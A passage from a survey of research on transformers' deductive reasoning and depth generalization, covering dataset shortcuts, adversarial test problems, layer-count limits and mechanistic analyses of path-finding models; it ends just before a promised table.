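The comparison between the iterative and all-at-once models at depth 5 needs qualification because some theories in the depth-3 datasets have conclusions deeper than 3, and only the iterative model's training examples include those conclusions.

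Each of the iterative model's training examples still involves only one rule, so the model did not learn depth-5 proofs directly. But examples from deep theories resemble the inputs that occur late in a deep test problem, when the theory already includes several derived facts. Researchers could measure the effect of this resemblance by removing all training steps whose conclusions are deeper than 3. Such steps are probably uncommon, and the one-step format seems more likely to explain most of the gap.

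### Prompting larger models with short proofs

Later studies tested written derivations on other models and other kinds of difficulty. In *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*, Saparov, Pang and colleagues (2023) prompted four existing models (GPT-3.5, PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5) with a few worked examples followed by a new problem, without training any of them. Their dataset, PrOntoQA-OOD, uses invented words, as in "every brimpus is a grimpus", so that models can't rely on knowledge of the world.

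The dataset lets researchers separately vary a proof's depth, its width (the number of premises in each step), and its mix of deduction rules. A program translates each sentence of the model's proof into logic and checks whether it follows from earlier ones. A proof counts as correct only if valid steps lead all the way to the goal.

In the depth experiment, the worked examples had depth 2 and the test problems had depths 2 to 5. Accuracy fell as the problems got deeper. It generally fell even when the examples were as deep as the test problem, so Saparov and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the difficulty of longer proofs rather than the mismatch in depth. GPT-3.5 was an exception on one type of rule, where its accuracy stayed high with examples of matching depth and fell with shallower ones.

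This control is useful because a low score at an unseen depth could just mean that deep problems are hard. ProofWriter passes a similar check, since its all-at-once model did well at depth 5 after training at that depth. The prompting results are harder to relate to training depth because the four models had been trained on huge amounts of text, which may contain much deeper proofs than the worked examples.

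### Nested expressions

Two further studies varied nesting, the number of levels of expressions inside other expressions. He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, trained small transformers to evaluate expressions such as

(1 or 1) or ((1 or 0) and (not 0))

where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. This expression has five operations but only three levels of nesting, because the three innermost parentheses don't depend on one another. A solver doesn't have to search for the right rule, as it does with a theory. It only has to work through the levels in the right order.

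He varied nesting separately from length (the number of operations). Among expressions of the same length, accuracy fell steeply as nesting increased (average correlation −0.92). Among expressions with the same nesting, the correlation between accuracy and length was only −0.21.

To handle deeper nesting, He built a loop of two models. A *locator* marks the parts that can be evaluated immediately, and a *replacer* substitutes their values and copies everything else. On the expression above, the first pass gives "1 or (1 and 1)", the second gives "1 or 1", and the third gives 1. As in ProofWriter, the models only have to evaluate one level at a time.

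After training up to nesting depth 5, the loop reached 66.7% accuracy at depth 12, while a model that answered directly scored 51.8%, about the same as guessing. The loop was still far less reliable than ProofWriter's. If any mistake reduces the final answer to a coin flip, 66.7% after twelve passes means each pass succeeded about 91% of the time. He notes that the measured decline was not strongly exponential, so errors in different passes were probably not independent.

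Copying may explain part of the difference. ProofWriter's model outputs only the new conclusion, and an ordinary program keeps the rest of the theory intact. He's replacer has to rewrite the expression on every pass, so it can damage parts that it should leave alone. ProofWriter also used a much larger, pretrained model. In another of He's tests, a looped model without the separate locate and replace steps dropped to almost zero accuracy by depth 8, which is worse than answering directly. A loop is therefore useful only if the individual steps are reliable.

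*Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports a similar pattern for expressions in propositional logic. General-purpose language models struggled with highly nested expressions, even when they were trained further or wrote out their reasoning, because small errors carried over into later steps. Large models trained from scratch on expressions of limited depth could handle only slightly deeper ones. Both kinds of model did better when they worked through the expression's parsed structure piece by piece, but the results were still imperfect.

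### When writing the proof hurts

These loops all break the problem into separate calls, but a model can also write a long derivation in one continuous text and give its answer at the end. In *Boule or Baguette*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) tested when this helps. They built a dataset of more than 23 million logical statements in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and trained models to judge whether each statement is true. Some models wrote a proof before the answer, and others answered directly. The training data included proofs up to the median length, and the test problems required longer ones.

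The dataset has four families of statements that differ in depth and breadth. Depth here is the number of distinct stages in the search for a proof, including dead ends, so it differs from the shallowest proof depth used in RuleTaker. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. One of the two narrow families is also very deep and consists of variations on the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two.

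Writing a proof generally helped on the two broad, shallower families and hurt on the two narrow ones. On the pigeonhole problems, the direct version of a 7-billion-parameter model beat the proof-writing version by as much as 50 percentage points. A major problem was that the proof-writing models sometimes never stopped, so they gave no answer. When they did finish, they tended to make fewer ordinary mistakes than the direct models, though a correct answer did not always come with a valid proof.

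Because the four families differ in more than depth and breadth, Tong and colleagues also studied a simpler task in which they could vary the two separately. The task has B separate chains (the breadth) of D symbols each (the depth), and the model must judge whether one symbol leads to another. It trains on pairs that are close together on a chain and is tested on pairs that are further apart. A tiny transformer either answers directly or first lists all the symbols on one chain.

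As breadth increased, the direct model's accuracy on distant pairs fell in proportion to 1/B², while the model that wrote the list stayed accurate. Greater depth instead favored the direct model. The maximum depth it could learn grew in proportion to the network's width, H, while the list-writing model's grew only with √H. Making the network four times as wide would therefore let the direct model handle chains four times as long, but the list-writing model only twice as long. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the length of the list, which makes the one relevant symbol harder to pick out. They caution that the larger models may fail for different reasons.

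The direct models' success on deep problems is weaker evidence of deduction than it may seem. In the chain task, every pair with a negative answer came from two different chains, so a model could answer correctly by learning which chain each symbol belongs to, without following any links. Pigeonhole problems can also have a shortcut. Their proofs can be exponentially long, but an efficient matching algorithm can determine whether every pigeon can have its own hole without writing one. A model that answers these problems correctly may have learned something closer to this algorithm than to constructing a proof.

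## Statistical features that predict the answer without deduction

A model can do well on pigeonhole problems by using a regularity specific to them. Zhang and colleagues argue that nearly all collections of logic problems contain such regularities, even randomly generated ones. A *statistical feature* is a property of a problem that correlates with the answer but does not determine it, such as the number of rules in the theory. A model that relies on such features can score very well on new problems from the same source but fail on problems from another.

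### Two samplers for the same problems

Zhang and colleagues defined a set of problems called SimpleLogic, with the limits on size and depth given in the first section. The problems all use one fixed template ("If tender, then homely"), so a model has little to learn apart from deduction. Zhang and colleagues also proved that BERT could solve every problem in the set with the right parameter values.

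The study used two samplers instead of drawing problems uniformly from the whole set. There are far more ways to write a large problem than a small one, so over 99.99% of uniform draws would have had the maximum of 30 predicates and 120 rules.

The *rule-priority* sampler first picks the number of predicates, rules and facts. It then fills in the rules and facts at random, picks a query, and runs forward chaining to find the answer.

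The *label-priority* sampler starts from the answers:

1. It arranges the predicates in levels and marks each one true or false at random.
2. It gives each predicate above the first level a rule whose conditions come from the previous level and have the same mark.
3. It adds random extra rules, except any that would lead from true conditions to a false conclusion.
4. It makes the true predicates of the first level the facts, and picks a query. The query's mark is the answer.

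Suppose the first level contains A (true) and H (false), and the second contains B (true) and G (false). Step 2 adds A → B and H → G. Step 3 could add "A and H → G" but not A → G. The only fact is A, so forward chaining derives B but not G, which matches their assigned truth values. The results always match because every rule that concludes a false predicate has at least one false condition.

Both samplers can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, but they produce a given problem with different frequencies. A model that had learned a correct deduction procedure would do well on problems from both samplers.

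### Accuracy within and across samplers

Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each sampler, 80,000 at each depth from 0 to 6, and set some aside for testing. They trained one BERT model on each sampler's problems and a third model on a mixture of the two. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
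| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
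| Both | Modified label-priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

At depth 6, the model trained on rule-priority problems scored 95.5% on problems of that type and 57.3% on label-priority problems. The network can learn to solve label-priority problems at that depth, since the model trained on them scored 99.0%. The label-priority model did badly on rule-priority problems from depth 1 onward and worst at depth 2, so long proofs can't be the main cause of its errors.

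Training on both samplers did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the label-priority sampler so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, the accuracy of the model trained on both samplers dropped to 55.2% at depth 6.

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the main experiment and found the same pattern. At depth 6, their rule-priority model scored 95.9% on problems from its own sampler and 50.0% on problems from the other. Their label-priority model scored 92.5% on rule-priority problems at depth 1, compared with 66.9% for the original model, but fell to 64.5% at depth 2. They also noticed that the share of False answers rises with depth. Depth is therefore a statistical feature in this dataset, and a model that always answered False would probably score above 50% on the deepest questions.

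Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, because the correct procedure is the same whichever sampler produced the problem. This is convincing evidence that BERT had not learned a procedure that covers all of SimpleLogic. But the rule-priority model scored at least 99.3% on both samplers up to depth 2, so it may have learned something more general about short proofs. Zhang and colleagues point out that it never reached 100% even at these depths, but this doesn't settle the question, because an approximate procedure would also make occasional errors.

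### Why more rules make a query more likely to be provable

In a theory without negation, adding a rule can make more statements provable but never makes a provable statement unprovable. This property, which logicians call monotonicity, suggests that problems with more rules will more often have the answer True, unless the dataset's designers prevent it.

A small example shows how well the number of rules can predict the answer. Suppose there are three predicates, A, B and C, with A as the only fact and C as the query. If every rule has one condition, there are six possible rules: A → B, A → C, B → A, B → C, C → A and C → B. C is provable if the theory contains A → C, or both A → B and B → C. For each number of rules, we can count how many of the possible theories prove C.

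| Number of rules | Possible theories | Theories that prove C | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Suppose a model answers True whenever there are three or more rules, regardless of their content. If each number of rules is equally common, the model is right 82.5% of the time, compared with 68% for always answering True.

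In the rule-priority data, too, the share of provable queries rises with the number of rules, from 49.9% in problems with 38 rules to 92.7% in problems with 80. Zhang and colleagues found the same trend in label-priority and uniformly drawn problems, although the exact relationship differs.

The number of facts predicts the answer in a similar way, since a fact is like a rule with no conditions. A less obvious feature is the branching factor, Zhang and colleagues' term for the average number of predicates per fact or rule. The four-rule theory from the first section has 11 predicates in six sentences, an average of about 1.8. Changing A → B to "A and H → B" raises the average to 2.0 and makes the query F unprovable, because nothing establishes H. Rules with more conditions are less likely to apply, so queries in the rule-priority data are less often provable when the branching factor is higher.

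Some features also correlate with provability in opposite directions under the two samplers, which helps explain why the models transfer so badly. In their own versions of the data, Vompa and Tammet found that how often the query's predicate appears in the problem had a correlation of 0.431 with provability in rule-priority problems and −0.068 in label-priority ones. The ratio of rules to facts had correlations of −0.139 and 0.437, so a model that learned to use it on one sampler would tend to give wrong answers on the other. The number of rules had a positive correlation in both (0.277 and 0.416), so this feature can't fully explain the poor transfer.

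### Removing one feature, and then several

To test whether BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rule-priority data in which that number no longer predicts the answer. For each number of rules, they discarded problems with the more common answer until half the remaining queries were provable.

Balancing the data only by discarding problems would have changed the mix of problem sizes. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only 339 would have remained, compared with 6,822 of the problems with 38 rules. To keep the original mix, they generated ten times as many problems, about 5.6 million, and selected from those. They balanced only the problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the data. Balancing problems with up to 110 rules would have required generating more than a hundred times the original number.

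At depth 6, the model trained on the ordinary rule-priority data scored 95.5% on ordinary problems but 88.3% on balanced ones. The balanced problems were selected from the same sampler's output, so the drop indicates that the model was using the number of rules. A new model trained on the balanced data scored 94.4% on balanced problems and 97.0% on ordinary ones. It scored 68.1% on label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model. The gain was smaller in the replication by Enström and colleagues, from 50.0% to 57.2%. Removing this feature helped, but most of the gap between the two samplers remained.

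Removing several features at once quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature value are provable. To keep the same number of these problems and make half of them unprovable, we need to generate at least 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems. Zhang and colleagues give an example for rule-priority data:

| Problems with | Share provable | Problems to generate |
|---|---|---|
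| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| 15 facts, the same branching factor and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These figures cover only one combination of values, and others could be more unbalanced. Researchers would also have to know which features to remove, and a network may learn to use features nobody has thought of. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features is infeasible.

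Their calculation assumes that researchers generate random problems and filter them. Asking several questions about each theory avoids some of that work. *RobustLR* (2022) uses a modified label-priority sampler with negation to control the mix of True and False answers within each theory. If the mix is even, no property of the theory as a whole can help a model choose between True and False. About half of RuleTaker's questions on each theory are also true. The number of rules is therefore unlikely to explain RuleTaker's results, but features of the query, such as how often its words appear in the rules, still could.

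### Writing the proof under a different sampler

Enström and colleagues also tested whether writing proofs makes models less dependent on the sampler. They used BART, a pretrained text-generating transformer similar in size to BERT. One version wrote a whole proof ending in the answer. Another chose one rule at a time, and an ordinary program applied the rule and updated the list of facts, much as in ProofWriter's iterative method. If a rule didn't apply, the program rejected it and the model chose again.

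The table gives overall accuracy for depths 0 to 6, all of which were in the training data.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, direct answer | Whole proof | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |

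Models that wrote out the whole proof still depended on the sampler, and they were less accurate even on familiar problems. The version trained on label-priority data answered False too often on deeper problems, apparently because False is more common there.

The step-by-step version stayed above 99% at every depth on both samplers, probably because most of its training examples only require predicting which rule applies next, and the number of rules is little help in predicting that. Its most common error was to write a rule that wasn't in the problem, often by leaving out a condition or substituting a synonym such as "courageous" for "fearless". This is probably a side effect of pretraining on ordinary English.

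### What this means for tests at unseen depth

The models in the SimpleLogic experiments were trained and tested on depths 0 to 6, so the results do not measure performance at unseen depths. They are still relevant to depth generalization because a feature that predicts the answer on shallow problems may also predict it on deeper ones from the same sampler. A model could then succeed at unseen depths without learning a deduction procedure.

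Vompa and Tammet's basic direct-answer model scored 77.1% at depths 7 to 12 on problems from the rule-priority sampler used for its training data, but only 48.2% on label-priority problems with the same depths and size limit. The first score alone would suggest that the model had learned a procedure that partly extends to deeper proofs, but the drop suggests that its success depended heavily on the sampler.

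RuleTaker's 98% accuracy at depths 4 and 5 may also reflect statistical features rather than deduction, because its test problems came from the generator that produced its training data. The score is still some evidence of deduction. Any features the model used would have had to stay very reliable at the new depths, and the simplest features are useless because the questions within each theory are balanced. A high score at unseen depths is much stronger evidence when the model also achieves it on problems from different samplers.

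### Adversarial attacks on RuleTaker models

Another way to look for shortcuts is to search for problems that a model gets wrong. Gaskell and colleagues did this with models trained on RuleTaker's data. Their best model, based on RoBERTa-large, answered 99.3% of the original test questions correctly.

A second transformer, the attacker, was trained to change each problem so that the first model would fail. It could negate the query, delete sentences, or replace a fact with a rule that derives it from other facts in the theory. For example, if the theory contains "Ann is tall" and "Bob is kind", the attacker could replace "Bob is kind" with "If Ann is tall then Bob is kind". It still follows that Bob is kind, but proving it takes an extra step.

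A logic solver worked out the correct answer after each set of changes, which was necessary because small changes to a theory often change what follows from it. Without this check, two standard attack methods that replace words or characters appeared to succeed more than 80% of the time, compared with only 22% and 10% with it.

Gaskell and colleagues' attacker fooled the model on 28.6% of problems, compared with 10.4% for random changes of the same types. When it could try 16 versions of each problem, it succeeded on nearly half. Its success rate also rose with proof length, from 19.3% for proofs that use one sentence to 30.0% for two and 47.4% for three or more.

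In one successful attack, the query was "Dave is big" and the altered theory contained the rule "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big". The attacker had deleted the facts that Fiona is round and Charlie is furry, so the query was no longer provable, but the model still answered True. It often made this kind of mistake when a fact at the start of a long proof was missing. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the model searches backward from the query but stops too soon. It also tended to fail when the query appeared among a rule's conditions, where it proves nothing, which looks more like a response to matching words than an incomplete search.

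Some of these failures may come from unfamiliar rules. The attacker's replacement rules often have conditions about one person and a conclusion about another. Clark and colleagues had already found that RuleTaker did badly on such rules, which its generator rarely produces. Gaskell and colleagues limited the attacker to three deletions and three replacements per problem to keep the altered problems reasonably close to the originals. They believe shortcuts play only a minor role, since otherwise the model would have failed more often.

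About 84% of the attacks that fooled RoBERTa-large also fooled the smaller RoBERTa-base, so the weaknesses were not specific to one network. Further training on the successful attacks raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the altered problems from 71.4% to 96.9%, without hurting its accuracy on the originals. The experiment did not include a new attacker trained against the improved model, so the further training may have fixed only the weaknesses the first attacker found.

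### Balancing depth and pairing opposite answers

Vompa and Tammet tried to remove shortcuts from the training data. Their standard model has eight layers and about 2.2 million parameters, far fewer than BERT, and isn't pretrained. Its input is symbols, each tagged as a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query, so it doesn't have to learn to parse English sentences. The training problems come from the rule-priority sampler and go up to depth 6, while the tests go up to depth 12.

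They first sorted unprovable queries by forward depth, as described in the first section, and included equal numbers of provable and unprovable queries at each depth.

This weakens the link between a theory's overall depth and the answer but doesn't remove it. A theory with an unprovable query yields no new facts beyond the query's depth, while one with a provable query may. Theories with provable queries should therefore still yield new facts for more rounds on average.

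The second measure adds a nearly identical problem with the opposite answer for each training problem. For example, in the four-rule theory with the extra rule "F and H → G", the query G is unprovable at forward depth 4. If we replace the extra rule with "B and E → G", G becomes provable in round 4. The depth and the number of facts, rules and conditions stay the same, so none of these can distinguish the two problems.

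The program makes a swap of this kind to turn an unprovable query into a provable one. Making a provable query unprovable is harder because random theories often contain several proofs of the same query. The program removes rules or facts one at a time until no proof is left, and usually adds a harmless replacement for each one it removes.

The next table shows how the correlations with provability changed in the rule-priority data.

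| Feature | Original problems | Added problems | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 |
| Occurrences of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |

The combined figures are close to zero partly because the added problems have the opposite correlations. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that a model that could tell original problems from added ones could still use the features within each group. Low correlations also don't rule out predictive features that combine several properties.

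To measure the effect on accuracy, they compared models trained with and without the pairs. Half of the paired set consisted of altered versions, so the total number of training problems was the same. All the models also learned to write out derivations during training, but the table shows only their direct answers, averaged over three runs. Unseen depths are in bold.

| Test sampler | Depth | Without pairs | With pairs |
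|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 0–6 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Rule-priority | **7–12** | 75.1 | 71.8 |
| Label-priority | 0–6 | 76.9 | 85.1 |
| Label-priority | **7–12** | 54.5 | 61.9 |
| Modified label-priority | 0–6 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| Modified label-priority | **7–12** | 78.0 | 78.7 |

On label-priority problems, the pairs raised accuracy by about 8 points at trained depths and 7 at unseen depths. The gain at trained depths varied widely between runs (standard deviation 6.4 points). The gain at unseen depths was steadier, but accuracy there was 61.9%, still much closer to guessing than to reliable deduction. On the modified label-priority sampler, the pairs made little difference. Accuracy at unseen depths on the training sampler fell by about 3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

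The pairs can also make the task too hard to learn. When the basic model was trained only on direct answers, adding the pairs reduced its accuracy on problems from its own sampler, at the depths it was trained on, from 87.9% to 55.7%, even though it had twice as many training problems. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that depends entirely on statistical features has nothing useful to learn from once those features are gone.

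## How many layers a proof needs

Even if training removes every shortcut, the number of layers still limits which unseen depths a direct-answer model can reach.

### One round of forward chaining per layer

Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT has enough layers for SimpleLogic by working out weights that make it carry out forward chaining. In their construction, the first layer only reads the input, turning each rule into a vector with four parts, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each part identifies a predicate and includes a number for whether it is known to be true. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true, and a fact becomes a rule with only dummy conditions.

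Each later layer performs one round in two stages. First, attention matches each condition with the rules that conclude it and copies its truth value from them, favoring a rule whose conclusion is already true. The copied value is between 0.8 and 1 if the condition is known to be true and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise. Second, the layer adds up the three values for each rule. The sum is at least 2.4 if all three conditions are true and at most 2.2 if any is false, so a threshold between these bounds lets the layer mark the conclusion as true only when all the conditions are.

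For the four-rule theory from the first section, layer 1 reads the text, layers 2 to 5 derive B, C, E and F, and layer 6 copies the value of F to the marker token that gives the answer. A query of depth 4 therefore takes six layers, and n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem of depth n − 2 or less. The 12-layer BERT with hand-set weights solved every problem up to depth 10, although SimpleLogic only goes up to depth 6.

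This result proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. BERT's failures across samplers suggest that ordinary training did not. The result also leaves open whether n layers can solve proofs deeper than n − 2.

### Combining rules instead

A model can cover more proof depth per layer if it combines rules before using any facts. For example, it can combine A → B and B → C into A → C, which skips a step. Vompa and Tammet compare this with forward chaining on a problem with the fact A, the rules A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E, and the query E.

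| Layer | Forward chaining derives | Combining rules derives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A → C, B → D, C → E |
| 2 | C | A → E, among others |
| 3 | D | E, from A and A → E |
| 4 | E | |

The table leaves out any layers needed to read the input and give the answer. Combining rules saves little here, but the saving grows quickly with depth because each round doubles the number of steps one rule can span. A chain of depth d takes d rounds of forward chaining but only about log₂ d rounds of combination, plus a final step to apply the fact. Going from depth 6 to depth 12 adds six rounds of forward chaining but only one round of combination.

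Attention can sometimes more than double the range with each layer. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied networks that judge whether two points in a graph are connected. The graph's links work in both directions, unlike if-then rules. If each point's vector lists everything within r links of it, a point can attend to any other point whose list overlaps with its own, up to 2r links away. It can then copy that point's list, which reaches another r links. The range triples with each layer, so L layers can cover distances up to 3^L.

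### Why several conditions make this expensive

Combination works well on chains because the number of possible results is limited. With 30 predicates, there are only 870 possible rules with one condition and a different conclusion (30 × 29). If a rule can have any number of conditions, each conclusion has more than 500 million possible sets of them.

Suppose a theory contains the rule C ∧ D → E, along with three rules that conclude C and three that conclude D, each with two conditions. Substituting these rules for C and D gives nine rules for E, most with four conditions if there is little overlap. If each of those conditions can also be concluded by three rules with two conditions each, the next substitution gives 9 × 3⁴ = 729 rules with up to eight conditions. If every rule had only one condition, the same two substitutions would give three rules and then nine.

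A model could avoid much of this work by combining only the useful rules, but Vompa and Tammet point out that finding an efficient order is a hard problem. Forward chaining doesn't have this difficulty because it only has to track which predicates are known.

To test this, they trained models with different numbers of layers on rule-priority problems up to depth 6. The next table shows the percentage of correct direct answers at depth 5, when every rule has the same number of conditions.

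| Layers | One condition | Two conditions | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 92 | 80 | 65 |
| 8 | 98 | 97 | 90 |

Two layers are too few for five rounds of forward chaining, so the 84% must come from something else, such as combined rules, statistical features or both. As the number of conditions rose, the shallower models lost much more accuracy than the eight-layer model, which we would expect if the shallower models relied on combined rules. Wider vectors improved the four-layer models by about nine points on three-condition rules but gave no significant gain with eight layers. This fits the same explanation, since combined rules take more space to store. The evidence is indirect, though, because changing the number of conditions also changes the statistical features of the problems.

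Having enough layers was also not sufficient. On label-priority problems of the same depth, the eight-layer model scored only 69%.

### The limit on any fixed number of layers

There may be some cleverer algorithm that solves every deduction problem in, say, 20 layers. Complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), whose result Ye and colleagues summarize, showed that standard transformers can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is, using a number of components that grows at a moderate (polynomial) rate. Deduction from if-then rules is *P-complete*, which means that any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time can be translated into a deduction problem. If TC⁰ circuits could solve every deduction problem, they could solve all of those other problems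 too. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

Besides that conjecture, the conclusion assumes that the number of layers stays fixed while the theories grow without limit, that the network's numbers have limited precision, and that its width grows no faster than polynomially. It applies only to models that answer directly, without writing out intermediate steps.

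The complexity argument rules out very little for theories of limited size. Each round of forward chaining has to derive at least one new predicate, so a theory with 30 predicates and at least one fact can't have a proof deeper than 29. By Zhang and colleagues' construction, 31 layers would be enough for all such theories. Complexity theory alone therefore can't explain a failure at depth 7 or 12, which depends on how many layers the model has and what it learned to do with them.

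### A trained model that climbs a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines the inner workings of a six-layer model trained to find paths in trees with 16 nodes, where each node has at most two children. The input lists the tree's edges in random order, then the goal, which is a node at the end of a branch, and then the root. The model writes the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. This is similar to deduction with one-condition rules, except that only one path leads to the goal.

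The model writes out the path, but it has to look ahead to choose the first node, because both branches at the root may look equally good. In one pass through its layers, it has to work out which branch leads to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

The six-layer model mainly works backward from the goal. The first layer copies each parent's name to the position of its child, and copies the goal to the end of the input. Each of the other five layers can then climb one edge by looking up the parent of the current node. A model with L layers can therefore climb L − 1 edges, and each additional edge takes one more layer, as in forward chaining.

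After the first layer, a probe can read each edge from the child's position almost perfectly. To check that the later layers use this information, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped attention outputs between trees. If layer 4 contributes only the node three edges above the goal, for example, its attention output should be interchangeable between two trees that share that node. They made such swaps for each layer in turn, and the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

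On longer paths, the last two layers behaved differently, and the swaps led to confident wrong answers. There the model switches to other methods. It uses some input positions that hold no useful information of their own, such as commas, to climb from other nodes in the tree at the same time, then joins these partial paths to the one from the goal. Replacing the contents of these positions with material from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges and almost none at five, but significantly hurt performance on longer paths.

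The other method is a guess in which the last two layers favor children of the current node that have children of their own, since a childless node can only be on the path if it is the goal. This works well on long paths because trees with long paths tend to have fewer branches along the way.

The 99.7% accuracy therefore includes answers from a reliable procedure, an extension of it and a heuristic. The test trees came from the same generator as the training trees, so the score doesn't measure performance on longer paths than those in training. The analysis covered only inputs that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upward, although the researchers' preliminary checks found similar mechanisms with other orders.

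### A trained model that merges reachable sets

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) found a mechanism closer to combining rules. Their graphs have one-way links, no cycles, and sometimes several paths between two points. Given a start and a goal, the model outputs the next point on a path to the goal. When they wrote the same problems as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", training went much the same way.

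Difficulty here is measured by *lookahead*, the number of steps the model has to search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Randomly generated graphs mostly have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a model trained on them did poorly even at 5. A six-layer model trained equally on lookaheads from 1 to 20, with data designed to make heuristics useless, was nearly perfect on every test set.

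In this model, each point's vector stores a set of points reachable from it. If point 1 can reach point 3, and point 3 can reach point 5, a layer can merge the two sets and record that point 1 can reach point 5. Because each layer does this for all points in parallel, the range can double with every layer.

To test this account, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and noted which changes affected the answer. They then altered the names and positions of points in the input to find what information each important weight depended on. From these results, they reconstructed the computation for 2,000 problems and checked whether an unbroken series of merges connected the start to the goal. Merging explained almost all of the trained models' answers but not those of an untrained model. The researchers note that the models may also use other methods on some problems.

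If every merge doubled the range, six layers could reach 64 steps ahead. A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 also worked at 13 and 14, but failed at 15 and beyond. Saparov and colleagues attribute this to the model often merging smaller sets than the largest ones available. Training didn't require larger merges. Four full doublings already reach 16 steps, so six layers could cover 12 even if some merges were inefficient.

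As the maximum number of points in the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger models didn't make success more likely. Letting the model write out its search reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still had trouble learning on larger graphs.

### What training can find

Some models use their full capacity. Ye and colleagues trained simplified transformers with two and three layers. The two-layer model was at least 99% accurate only for points up to 9 links apart, and the three-layer model only for points up to 27, matching the predicted limits of 3² and 3³. Ye and colleagues also proved that no choice of nonnegative weights lets this simplified network exceed those limits.

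*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) studied chains of facts in which the model has to name the item at the end, so random guessing would not be right half the time. Its theory predicts that a three-layer model can always solve three steps, can solve four only when the facts come in a suitable order, and can't solve five. The trained model was perfect at three steps, 46.1% accurate at four and 25.1% at five.

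Ye and colleagues' analysis also shows that training mostly on graphs within a model's capacity strengthens the correct algorithm, while too many graphs beyond capacity strengthen a heuristic of treating two points as connected if both have many links. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 points was almost perfect on similar graphs. It failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-point chains, even though no two connected points in them are more than nine links apart. When the researchers removed the graphs beyond capacity from the training data, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm. If the same holds for deduction, adding deeper proofs to the training data could make a shallow model worse, even on proofs it has enough layers for.

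Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied models that write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then goes back and tries another. They proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can check before each move whether the goal is within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. With eight layers, that is 33 steps. Like the proof by Zhang and colleagues, theirs shows that suitable weights exist.

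Ma and Sojoudi's proof about learning covers only a two-layer model, which doesn't look ahead beyond the next move. The first layer is fixed, training adjusts only part of the second, and the training data consist of one specially designed graph with its points relabeled in every possible way. Under these conditions, the model provably learns to search any graph with the same number of points. In an experiment with 16 points, it eventually chose valid moves in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs. An earlier paper, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), proved that one-layer models can learn to find paths in trees by writing out the steps. Neither proof shows that training would find a long direct computation spread over many layers.

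### Where each algorithm would stop

These results let us predict how a direct-answer model would behave at unseen proof depths. Suppose it needs two layers to read the input and give the answer, as in Zhang and colleagues' construction, and uses the rest for deduction. The table shows the greatest proof depth it could reach with each algorithm, assuming that combination doubles the range at every layer.

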